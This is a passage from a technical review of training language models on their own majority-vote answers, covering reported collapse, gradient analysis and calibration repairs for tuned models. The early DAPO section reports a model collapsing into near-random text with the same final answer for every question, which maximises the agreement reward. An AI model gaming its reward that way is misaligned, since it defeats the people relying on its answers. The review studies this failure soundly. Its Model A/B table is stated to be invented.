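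On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance with true labels, and then fell sharply before the model had finished its first pass through the data. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar collapse.

The reward didn't reveal the problem, because measured agreement suddenly rose as accuracy fell. The KL divergence from the starting model rose too. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. A model that always gives one answer earns the highest possible reward, whatever the question is. Someone who looked at the samples for a single question would see them all agree, and would have to compare answers across questions to discover the failure.

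Other experiments ended similarly. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), vote-rewarded training collapsed on both MATH and a version of DAPO. In one example, the model reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several combinations of model and subject over long runs, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH remained stable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that every method that draws its reward from the model's own outputs eventually failed, whatever the training settings, though these methods helped at first when the model's initial confidence matched correctness.

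Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate with labels for just 1% of the DAPO problems.
- They took the labels from the starting model's votes and kept them fixed. A constant answer no longer earns full reward, because the labels differ between questions. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by accuracy or by vote share. The model kept improving over three passes.

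When they trained on just the 30 questions of AIME 2024, accuracy didn't collapse, but on nearly every question the model's samples all came to give the same answer. They suggest training stopped changing the model once the votes were unanimous. If accuracy was near the 40% that Zuo and colleagues reached with the same model and questions, the vote shares were about 60 points too high as estimates of accuracy.

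### Why wrong labels can cancel

Wilson and colleagues explain how training on wrong votes can correct a wrong plurality. All questions share the model's parameters, and each training step adds up the updates from a whole batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output, and the updates from the other questions accounted for the rest.

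In the first batch of a run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's most common answer was wrong on 76 of the questions that contributed to the comparison. The combined update still pushed the model toward the correct answer on 82% of those 76. So a wrong label does little harm on its own question unless the errors on many questions push the model in the same direction.

They write the update from votes as

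G_vote = (1 − δ) G_true + E

where G_true is the update that true labels would give, δ is the part of it that the votes fail to deliver, and E is at right angles to it. A positive δ only makes the step smaller, while E turns it in a different direction. To see when E matters, take B vectors with root-mean-square length s and average pairwise alignment ρ. The length of their sum satisfies

‖Σ vᵢ‖² = B s² [1 + (B − 1) ρ]

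If the vectors share no direction, ρ is zero and the sum grows only as √B. If they share one, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B. Let ε be the fraction of questions with wrong labels, and use the subscripts e and t for the errors and the true updates. The length of E relative to G_true is then R, where

R² = ε (sₑ²/sₜ²) · [1 + (εB − 1) ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1) ρₜ]

Suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and true updates are equally long, δ is zero and ρₜ is 0.02. If the errors share no direction, R is 0.29 and the update is 16 degrees off course with 256 questions, and less than 6 degrees off with 2,560. If the errors are as aligned with each other as the true updates are, the update is 28 degrees off with 256 questions, and no batch size brings it below 27 degrees.

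Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities by computing the update for each response and reweighting it under different rewards. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the true updates of two questions was 0.022 when the plurality was right and 0.007 when it was wrong. The average cosine for the errors was below 0.0005, about the same as for a random reward.

Wilson and colleagues then compared whole updates on five models. Two updates from true labels differ if they come from different questions, so they used the similarity between two such updates as the standard. The last column gives the estimated cosine for a very large batch, corrected for this variation. A value of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

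| Model | True against true | Vote against true | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The agreement is close in every model, but the Llama estimates are less precise. The confidence interval for the 3B model extends down to 0.92, which corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees.

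The comparison also left out questions on which the model's samples were all right or all wrong, because true labels give no update there. This removed 92 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. But the vote can still reward a wrong answer when all the samples are wrong. When Wilson and colleagues included the omitted questions, R for that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, which widens the angle from about 22 to 28 degrees. The corrected cosine barely changed, at 0.985, so the added errors don't appear to share a direction either.

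A further test shows that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, the corrected cosine stayed at about 1. The cosine fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same fraction by rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. When they flipped 31% by this rule, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction.

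### Where the equivalence ends

Similar updates at each step didn't produce equally good models. The table compares the MATH-500 results of the vote-trained and label-trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base after 20 training steps on the same questions.

| Change from the base model, in points | Single sample | Maj@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on votes | +23.7 | +2.6 |
| Trained on true labels | +26.2 | +9.9 |

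Training on votes produced about 90% of the single-sample improvement that training on true labels did, but only about a quarter of the improvement in maj@64. Maj@64 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the batch size for vote training didn't clearly help. After 10 steps on the hardest problems, maj@64 was about 55%, compared with 58% for true labels, though this gap could be due to chance.

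One possible cause of the gap is that the errors at different steps are not completely independent. The average cosine between them was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true updates, and the sum of the errors grew slightly faster than expected by chance. Wilson and colleagues don't establish that this explains the gap.

Their runs are also too short to rule out collapse. They lasted 26 steps of 256 questions, or about 6,700 questions, while the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. In the vote-trained run, the entropy of the outputs was already rising sharply after step 15.

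Batch size may help explain the difference between the two experiments. Wilson and colleagues estimated, for three models, that the shared signal exceeds the variation between questions once a batch has 37 to 66 questions. Shafayat and colleagues used batches of 16. But unrelated errors can also cancel over successive steps, so a small batch alone probably doesn't cause collapse.

### A good training signal can be poor evidence

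Agreement between samples can help improve a model even if it isn't good evidence that a particular answer is right. In training, a wrong label on one question matters little if the rest of the batch outweighs it, but the rest of the batch doesn't help a person who asks that question.

A MATH-500 problem from Shen and colleagues' experiments shows the difference. The task is to find the smallest integer x for which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, and a common mistake gives 3. TTRL raised the 1.5B model's overall accuracy from 22% to 70%, but all 32 of the trained model's samples on this problem gave 3. Shen and colleagues picked the example because it was extreme, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are.

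Wilson and colleagues give a better idea of how often training on votes corrects or spoils a model's most common answer. Their base model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard, held-out problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, but it was still wrong on the other 53. It went from right to wrong on only three of the remaining 68 problems.

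On the training questions, wrong plurality answers also gained vote share. In the vote-trained run, the plurality answer's average vote share exceeded single-sample accuracy by 0.09 at the start and by 0.15 later. This gap can only come from questions where the plurality answer is wrong. In the run trained on true labels, it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10.

Shen and colleagues audited the rewards in TTRL. With the 1.5B model on MATH-500, about 94% of rewards were correct both early and late in training. In the last 15 updates, 82% of the incorrect rewards were false positives, meaning rewards for wrong answers. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, only 76% of rewards over the whole run were correct on MATH-500, and only 61% on the 40 questions of AMC 2023.

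These counts also let us estimate how far the vote shares exceeded accuracy during training. Every sample that matches the plurality earns a reward, so the fraction of rewarded samples is the mean vote share. The fraction of questions with a wrong plurality is at least the fraction of samples that are false positives.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whole TTRL run | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with a correct reward of 1 | 58.5% | 40.9% |
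| Samples with a false-positive reward | 23.4% | 37.9% |
| **Mean vote share** | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| **Highest possible plurality accuracy** | 76.6% | 62.1% |

The vote shares were therefore too high by at least 5 points on MATH-500 and 17 points on AMC 2023, on average over the run. The final AMC model was right in 49.5% of samples, and on half of the questions none of its 32 samples was right. The questions had almost split into those it always solved and those it never solved. The same model, trained instead on true labels for the same 40 questions, was right in 88.2% of samples and solved 95% of the questions at least once in 32 samples. Training on the test answers is an unrealistic advantage, but the result shows that the model could learn most of the answers that the vote had suppressed.

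### Charts, where training on consensus lowered accuracy

Khanbayov and Kurban found no benefit from training a model on its own consensus about charts. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, and took its most common answer across eight drawings of the same data as the training label. They fine-tuned it with LoRA for three passes over 250 examples from five chart types and tested it on those types and two others.

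The accuracy of the vote fell in all five runs, by 4 to 21 points on the chart types used in training and by 10 to 27 points on the two held-out types. Single-drawing accuracy on the training types fell in three runs and rose by at most one point in the other two. On the held-out types, it fell in every run, while agreement rose in every run.

Several differences from the mathematics experiments could explain the result:

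- **Shared errors.** A model that misreads one scatter plot may misread others in the same way. Its accuracy on scatter plots was only 20% to 32% before training, and in two of the three datasets it fell to 6% or less. Wilson and colleagues predict that training on votes will fail when errors recur across questions, but nobody has measured whether the errors on these charts push the model in a common direction.
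- **Training method and data.** Khanbayov and Kurban used SFT on fixed labels and passed over the same few examples three times. Wilson and colleagues used reinforcement learning with new questions and updated votes at every step. Fixed labels alone are unlikely to be the cause, since they made training more stable for Shafayat and colleagues.
- **Model.** Most of the large gains in mathematics come from Qwen models, which Wilson and colleagues note can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Much of that ability may already be present and need only a little training to appear.

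The chart result is also hard to attribute to wrong labels because Khanbayov and Kurban don't report a matching run with correct labels. Accuracy fell more on chart types that weren't in the training data, so the fine-tuning itself may have damaged the model. They point out that Kaya and colleagues reported gains from a similar method on natural images, so their experiment shows that training on consensus can fail, but not that it usually does.

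### Whether the votes still rank answers

After training on consensus in the chart experiment, the AUROC of agreement fell in all five runs on the chart types used in training, by 0.014 to 0.124. On the other two types it rose in all five runs, by 0.009 to 0.100, even though accuracy fell more on those types.

We would expect the fall if training increased agreement on the most common answer whether it was right or wrong. The rise is harder to explain. Perhaps most of the questions the model newly got wrong had divided votes, which would make these errors easy to flag. The held-out set had only 100 examples per run, and three of the five runs used the same charts, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

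Shen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that agreement can remain informative in mathematics. They tested whether requiring a minimum number of votes would filter out false positives, using 92,160 responses from a run with the 1.5B model on MATH-500. Among samples that gave the plurality answer, 98.9% were right when at least 24 of 32 samples agreed, compared with 78.6% when fewer did. But a separately trained checker had corrected the rewards in this run, so ordinary TTRL could give a worse result.

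Vote share can also rise when a model is trained on true labels instead of votes. In Wilson and colleagues' run with true labels, the vote share among readable answers rose from 38% at step 1 to 55% at step 26, while plurality accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 37%. The gap between the two, a measure of average overconfidence, grew from 4 to 18 points. Each step used new questions, so the model wasn't just repeating answers it had already learned.

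If unreadable answers count as disagreement, this run repaired average calibration instead of damaging it. At both steps, about a third of the responses had no readable answer. Counting them lowers the vote share to 26% at step 1 and 37% at step 26, so the vote share starts 9 points below plurality accuracy and ends about equal to it.

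## Attempts to recover the lost signal

Tuning can inflate vote shares, saturate them or promote wrong answers. No single repair works for all three problems, so when one works, we learn something about which problem tuning caused. Most published repairs adjust a model's token probabilities rather than its votes, so their results are a less reliable guide to votes outside multiple-choice questions.

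### Raising the temperature

The simplest repair is to raise the temperature above 1. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this on models Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models' probabilities were badly calibrated on three evaluations, and a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed all three. Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

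Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1, so it exactly reverses sharpening with an exponent of T. Suppose a base model gives three one-token answers shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and tuning sharpens them with an exponent of 2.5. The shares become 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2.5 restores the original values.

No increase in temperature can restore the original ranking once tuning has moved a different answer into first place. In an earlier example, a small reward advantage raised the second answer's share from 0.30 to 0.76. At a temperature of 2.5, that share falls to 0.52, but the answer that originally led has only 0.28.

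The Anthropic result therefore suggests that tuning mostly inflated these models' probabilities, by a similar amount on each evaluation. Tuning may still have promoted some wrong answers, because calibration is an average over many answers. If the answers that tuning promoted to 0.76 are right about half the time, a corrected confidence of 0.52 is well calibrated, but it can't be used to separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

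A temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another. *BaseCal* fitted temperatures for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four question-answering datasets. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.089 higher on average when the temperature was fitted on a different dataset from the one used for testing. If the model is usually right on the questions used for fitting, the temperature will be too low for questions the model usually gets wrong.

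In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared fitting a temperature with further training. They fine-tuned four preference-tuned models to answer 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter, then tested them on 2,000 others from the same three datasets.

| ECE | No correction | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
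| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Rescaling with a single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the error, so inflation probably explains about half of it. Fine-tuning removed more and also raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. This fits the theory that training on the log loss should produce calibration on questions like those in the training data. On a fourth dataset, not used in training, fine-tuning did better than the single temperature for only two of the four models.

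### Changing how the model picks tokens

Besides temperature, the decoding method also affects which tokens a model produces. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared up to nine decoding methods on three preference-tuned models, measuring how well token probabilities separated good responses from bad ones in question answering, summarisation, translation and programming. The score is the benefit of rejecting the most uncertain responses first, as a percentage of the benefit of rejecting the worst responses first, so a perfect ranking scores 100.

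In one comparison of decoding methods, contrastive search, which penalises repetition within a response, worked best on average, but its gains over always taking the most probable token were small. With sequence probability as the confidence measure, the average score rose from 23.6 to 24.0 for a Llama 3 model after RLHF and from 30.5 to 31.4 for Zephyr, the DPO version of Mistral that Liu also tested. On TriviaQA alone, the Llama model's score fell from 20.8 to 16.9.

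The best method also depended on the training stage. Beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, gave better results in more cases after SFT than after RLHF. RLHF made the ranking worse on TriviaQA but tended to improve it on translation, so Hashimoto and colleagues found no general loss of discrimination. DPO improved the ranking in fewer cases than RLHF.

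The methods in the main comparison are deterministic, so each gives the same response every time and there are no votes to count. To get more varied samples from a tuned model, a user has to change the random sampling instead. Li and colleagues tried raising the temperature, sampling only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and using a form of beam search that favours variety. None of these detected errors as well as the fine-tuned models described below.

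Raising the sampling temperature can also introduce errors into a response's reasoning. Temperature applies to every token, so a 500-token solution has 500 opportunities for an extra slip. The final answers then vary partly because of these errors, and that part of the variation doesn't recover the uncertainty the model had before tuning.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

If the base model is still available, its probabilities can replace those of the tuned model. The tuned model writes an answer, and the base model then processes the same question and answer without generating anything. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the tokens of the answer:

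c = (1/N) Σ P_base(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens. *BaseCal*, published in January 2026, introduced this method. The table shows the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four datasets.

| Confidence measure | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the tuned model's samples | 0.244 | 0.493 | 0.364 | 0.465 |
| Tuned model's token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 |
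| The same, with a temperature fitted to labelled answers | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| Base model's token probabilities | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.187 | 0.296 |

The base model's probabilities are much better calibrated than the other measures that need no labels. The comparison is unfair to sample agreement, though, because semantic entropy isn't a probability and had to be rescaled to between 0 and 1 before its expected calibration error could be computed. Vote shares from the same samples might have been better calibrated.

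On TriviaQA, adjusting the tuned model's probabilities with a temperature fitted on labels worked about as well as using the base model. The Brier scores were also nearly equal, at 0.170 and 0.172 respectively. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It improves both with calibration and with how well the confidence separates right from wrong answers. Since both methods were nearly calibrated, they must have separated the answers about equally well. The tuned model's probabilities had therefore kept most of their ranking on this dataset, and the main damage was that they were too high.

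On the other three datasets, the base model's probabilities were far from calibrated, possibly because they were averaged over tokens. Suppose the base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, and the tuned model puts it after four words that are certain once the sentence has begun. The average over the five tokens is 0.88. The average therefore depends on wording, and the theoretical reasons to expect calibrated vote shares don't apply to it.

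Running a second model also takes time and memory. A lighter version trains a single linear layer to convert the tuned model's final internal states into those of the base model. The training needs questions but no answers. On TriviaQA, this gave an ECE of 0.039, close to the base model's 0.031. The information behind the base model's confidence must therefore still be present in the tuned model, in a form that a linear layer can recover. This fits Tan and colleagues' success in detecting repeated errors from internal states.

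*BaseCal* also compares the versions of OLMo 2 7B saved after each training stage. These are the ECEs on TriviaQA:

| Confidence measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| Linear layer | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

The token probabilities became less calibrated at each stage, while the rescaled semantic entropy became more calibrated. A rise in one kind of miscalibration therefore doesn't reliably predict a rise in the other. The linear layer worked after every stage, so neither DPO nor RLVR had erased the information it uses.

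### Questions on which the two models disagree

Another approach fits a temperature to the tuned model's probabilities, using the base model's probabilities as the target instead of labelled answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that the obvious way to do this makes the tuned model underconfident, because the two models often choose different answers.

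A base model's top probability estimates how often its own answer is right, not how often the tuned model's answer is right. Suppose the two models disagree on 30% of questions, and on those questions the tuned model is right 50% of the time and the base model 30% of the time. The tuned model's overall accuracy is then higher by 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.06. Even if the base model is perfectly calibrated and the tuned model copies its confidence exactly, the tuned model will be underconfident by 0.06 on average.

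Questions on which the tuned and base models prefer different answers also distort the fitted temperature. Suppose a question has two options, the tuned model prefers A, and the base model gives A a probability of 0.4. Raising the temperature lowers the tuned model's probability for A toward 0.5 but never below it. The closest match to 0.4 is therefore at an infinite temperature, so every question like this pushes the fitted temperature up.

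Luo, Wang and colleagues state that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. This is correct for two options but not always for four. If the tuned model gives A a slightly higher probability than B, and both models give C and D low probabilities, a finite temperature can fit best even though the base model ranks B first.

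Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) fits the temperature only on questions where the tuned model and a pre-trained reference model choose the same answer. For Gemma 3 12B, it reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) across MMLU subjects from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for a temperature fitted to a small number of labelled answers. The reference can also be the base version of a different model. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

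DACA also reduced calibration error after every training stage of the Tulu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the medical questions, the uncorrected ECE was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR, and DACA lowered these to between 0.046 and 0.060. In Liu's free-text tests, by contrast, samples from this family were hardly any more alike after DPO and RLVR than before.

Leaving out disagreements introduces its own bias. If two models are more likely to be right when they agree, the base model's confidence is too low on the questions that DACA uses. DACA then applies the fitted temperature to the disagreements too, where the tuned model is probably right less often. The two errors may partly cancel on average, but that doesn't correct the confidence on individual questions.

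*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that tuned models typically disagreed with their base models on 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, and on 46.7% in MathQA, a set of word problems. Adding some of the disagreements back into the fit improved calibration until roughly half were included, and adding more made it worse.

The solution weights each question on which the models disagree by the product of two numbers. The first is the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice divided by its probability for its own choice. If the base model gives A 0.4 and B 0.3 and the tuned model chooses B, this ratio is 0.75. The second is the average of the same ratio across one or more other base models. If that average is 0.8, the question has a weight of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, compared with 1 for a question on which the models agree. If the base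 model instead gives A 0.8 and B 0.05, the first ratio is about 0.06 and the question has very little weight.

| Average ECE | No correction | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 models | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA, 7 models | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

SupportCal improves on DACA by about 0.02, while DACA improves on the uncorrected models by 0.19 to 0.25, so most of the benefit comes from applying any reasonable temperature. This is more evidence that much of the damage to multiple-choice probabilities is inflation.

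Both temperature methods leave the tuned model's answers unchanged, as does scoring them with the base model. All three use the base model's token probabilities. The experiments didn't compare votes among base samples with votes among tuned samples, so they don't show that a base model's votes are better evidence.

### Choosing between accuracy and calibration

A user could instead take both the answers and the confidence from the base model. The loss in accuracy may be slight on multiple-choice questions, but it is often large in mathematics, as it was for OLMo 3 on GSM8K.

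Calibration can make up for lower accuracy if the user can leave some questions unanswered. Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model has a vote share of 0.95 on half of 100 questions and 0.25 on the other half, so it gets 60 right on average. A tuned model gets 80 right, but all its samples agree on every question, so agreement can't show which 20 are wrong. The tuned model is better if we have to answer everything. But if we can pass questions to a person, we can use the base model only where its vote share is 0.95, which gives on average 47.5 right answers, 2.5 wrong ones and 50 referrals.

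If referring a question has no downside, the base model is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold is higher if the base model is less informative or referrals have a significant downside. Taking answers from the tuned model and confidence from the base model is a limited way to get the benefits of both, because the confidence is least reliable on questions where the models disagree, which are the ones where tuning changed the answer.

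When Xiao and colleagues rewarded a model for calibration alone, it ended up guessing among four options, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error. In another version, they also trained on the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration. Compared with the simpler fine-tuning, this raised the Llama model's accuracy on the three training datasets from 64% to 83%, but it also raised the expected calibration error from 0.024 to 0.090. On a fourth dataset, not used in training, both versions scored 80%.

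They interpret this as a sign that above some level of accuracy, a model can't be perfectly calibrated. But a model with 83% accuracy would be perfectly calibrated if it always gave a confidence of 0.83, so the limit must come from what the model is able to learn, not from calibration itself. That constant confidence wouldn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so a low expected calibration error alone is a poor goal for a repair.

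### Training a model to vary when it is unsure

When a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, rescaling the vote shares can't reveal the error. Li and colleagues found this repetition in about 12% of a Llama model's errors in a pilot test, so they retrained the models.

The SFT version of the method trains the model on several wordings of the correct answer to each question. A language model writes the wordings, and sets whose members don't all mean the same thing are discarded. The DPO version uses a list of varied wordings as the preferred response and a list of near copies as the rejected response.

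Both versions teach a model to vary its wording rather than its meaning. Yet semantic entropy rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. This is probably because a model that has learned the answer can word it in many ways without changing it, while a model that has not tends to change the answer when it changes the words. Yu and colleagues' reward instead directly favours disagreement among wrong answers.

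The table shows averages that we can calculate from the results for three models on three datasets. Ordinary SFT used one answer per question.

| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 64.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.736 | 55.2% |
| Diverse SFT | 0.749 | 58.5% |
| Diverse DPO | 0.746 | 65.8% |
| Diverse SFT, then diverse DPO | 0.761 | 58.4% |

Ordinary SFT produced about half of the largest gain in AUROC, so variety isn't the only cause of the gain. All the versions with SFT also lost accuracy on TriviaQA. That loss can raise AUROC without any change in how a model handles its original errors, if its samples disagree on the questions it newly gets wrong.

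The DPO version avoids this problem. Its accuracy hardly changed, and its AUROC rose in eight of nine cases. DPO often makes samples more alike, but this result shows that it can make disagreement more informative if the preference data favour variety.

Li and colleagues also counted missed errors, using an entropy threshold that 80% of right answers fall below. On NQ-Open, 33.7% of wrong answers were below the threshold before diverse SFT and 19.0% afterward. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. These improvements are larger than the changes in AUROC would suggest. If the threshold stayed fixed while entropy rose for all answers, more right answers would also have risen above it.

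Li and colleagues report that entropy from a retrained model also helps predict errors in the original model's answers. A developer could therefore keep the original model for answering and use the retrained copy's entropy to flag likely errors, though this would require running both models.

### Challenging a unanimous answer

We can also give the model new information and see whether its answer changes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) did this with medical exam questions in *Unanimously Wrong*. They first drew eight samples per question from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, one of three main datasets, all eight samples agreed on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these answers were wrong.

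For each unanimous answer, the model wrote search queries to find evidence against it. A search system then retrieved medical documents, and the model answered eight more times with a prompt that included the documents and an instruction to consider the opposing case. The original answer counted as flipped if it no longer won a majority. Across the three datasets, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones.

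Control experiments on MedQA suggest that the evidence caused the flips. The instruction alone flipped none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents flipped 1.0% of the wrong ones. The opposing evidence with a neutral instruction flipped 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of right ones.

These last figures correspond to 12 wrong answers and about 23 right ones, so only about a third of the flipped answers were errors. Of the 711 answers that did not change when challenged, 88 were wrong, or 12.4%, barely below the original 13.4%. A flip is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but an unchanged answer is only slightly more likely to be right than it was before the challenge.

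The fraction of the eight new samples that kept the original answer was more informative than whether the answer flipped. Its AUROC was 0.64 on MedQA, where agreement among the original samples can't do better than 0.5. Adding a measure of whether the eight written explanations supported each other raised the AUROC to 0.685, and adding the response's probability raised it to 0.730. As with Liu's token entropy, the unanimous samples still contained some information about which answers were wrong.

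Some models change their answers too easily. Llama 3.1 8B flipped 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers but also up to 28.3% of its right ones. The test is also slow, taking a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 for the original answers. It doesn't show whether tuning caused the errors, because the experiments included no base models. The opposing evidence comes from outside the model, so a flip adds new information rather than recovering what the samples contained before tuning.

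Wang, Wang and Yang use these scores to decide which unanimous answers to give and which to withhold. With a target error rate of 15%, their method gave 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. That target is lenient, since only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong. With more labelled questions, the method could also meet a 10% target, but it then gave only 22% of the unanimous answers.

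### A check for a new model

Before choosing a repair, a user can test whether unanimity among a particular model's samples is informative. The first step needs no labelled answers. The user collects 1,000 questions like those the model will face, draws ten samples for each at the temperature they plan to use, and groups the samples by meaning. If all ten samples agree on 400 of the questions, the single-cluster rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. It's worth reading some of the groups to check that they don't combine contradictory answers, and comparing answers across questions to check that the model isn't giving the same answer to everything.

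The second step is to choose 100 unanimous and 100 split questions at random and find the correct answers. The invented results below are for two models with the same single-cluster rate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plurality answers, unanimous questions | 12 of 100 | 43 of 100 |
| Wrong plurality answers, split questions | 45 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| **Difference in error rate** | 33 points | 4 points |
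| **95% confidence interval** | 21 to 45 points | −10 to 18 points |

Agreement among Model A's samples is informative but overstates their accuracy. Its unanimous answers have a vote share of 1 but are right about 88% of the time, so the user can relabel them as 88% and the split answers as 55%. Model B's pattern resembles the one estimated for Liu's tuned Qwen model. Its unanimous answers may be no more reliable than the others, and relabelling can't change that. A user would need a different signal, such as token entropy, a second model or outside evidence.

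We can use the same binomial test as Wang, Wang and Yang to decide whether model A is safe enough. If its true error rate on unanimous questions were 20%, we would see 12 or fewer errors in 100 only about 2.5% of the time, so the rate is probably below 20%. Showing that a rate is very low takes more labels. Even with no errors in 100, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%.

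How much the result helps depends on the single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which all samples agree. If that rate is 95%, the remaining questions can contain only a small part of the errors unless the model is very accurate. Drawing more samples may then reveal disagreement that ten samples missed. If the base model is available, running both steps on it with the same grouping method will show whether tuning caused the problem or the base model already had it.

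The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones the system will face in use. The Qwen3-8B system was wrong on 13.4% of its unanimous answers to MedQA, but on 79.0% of its unanimous answers to MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions.
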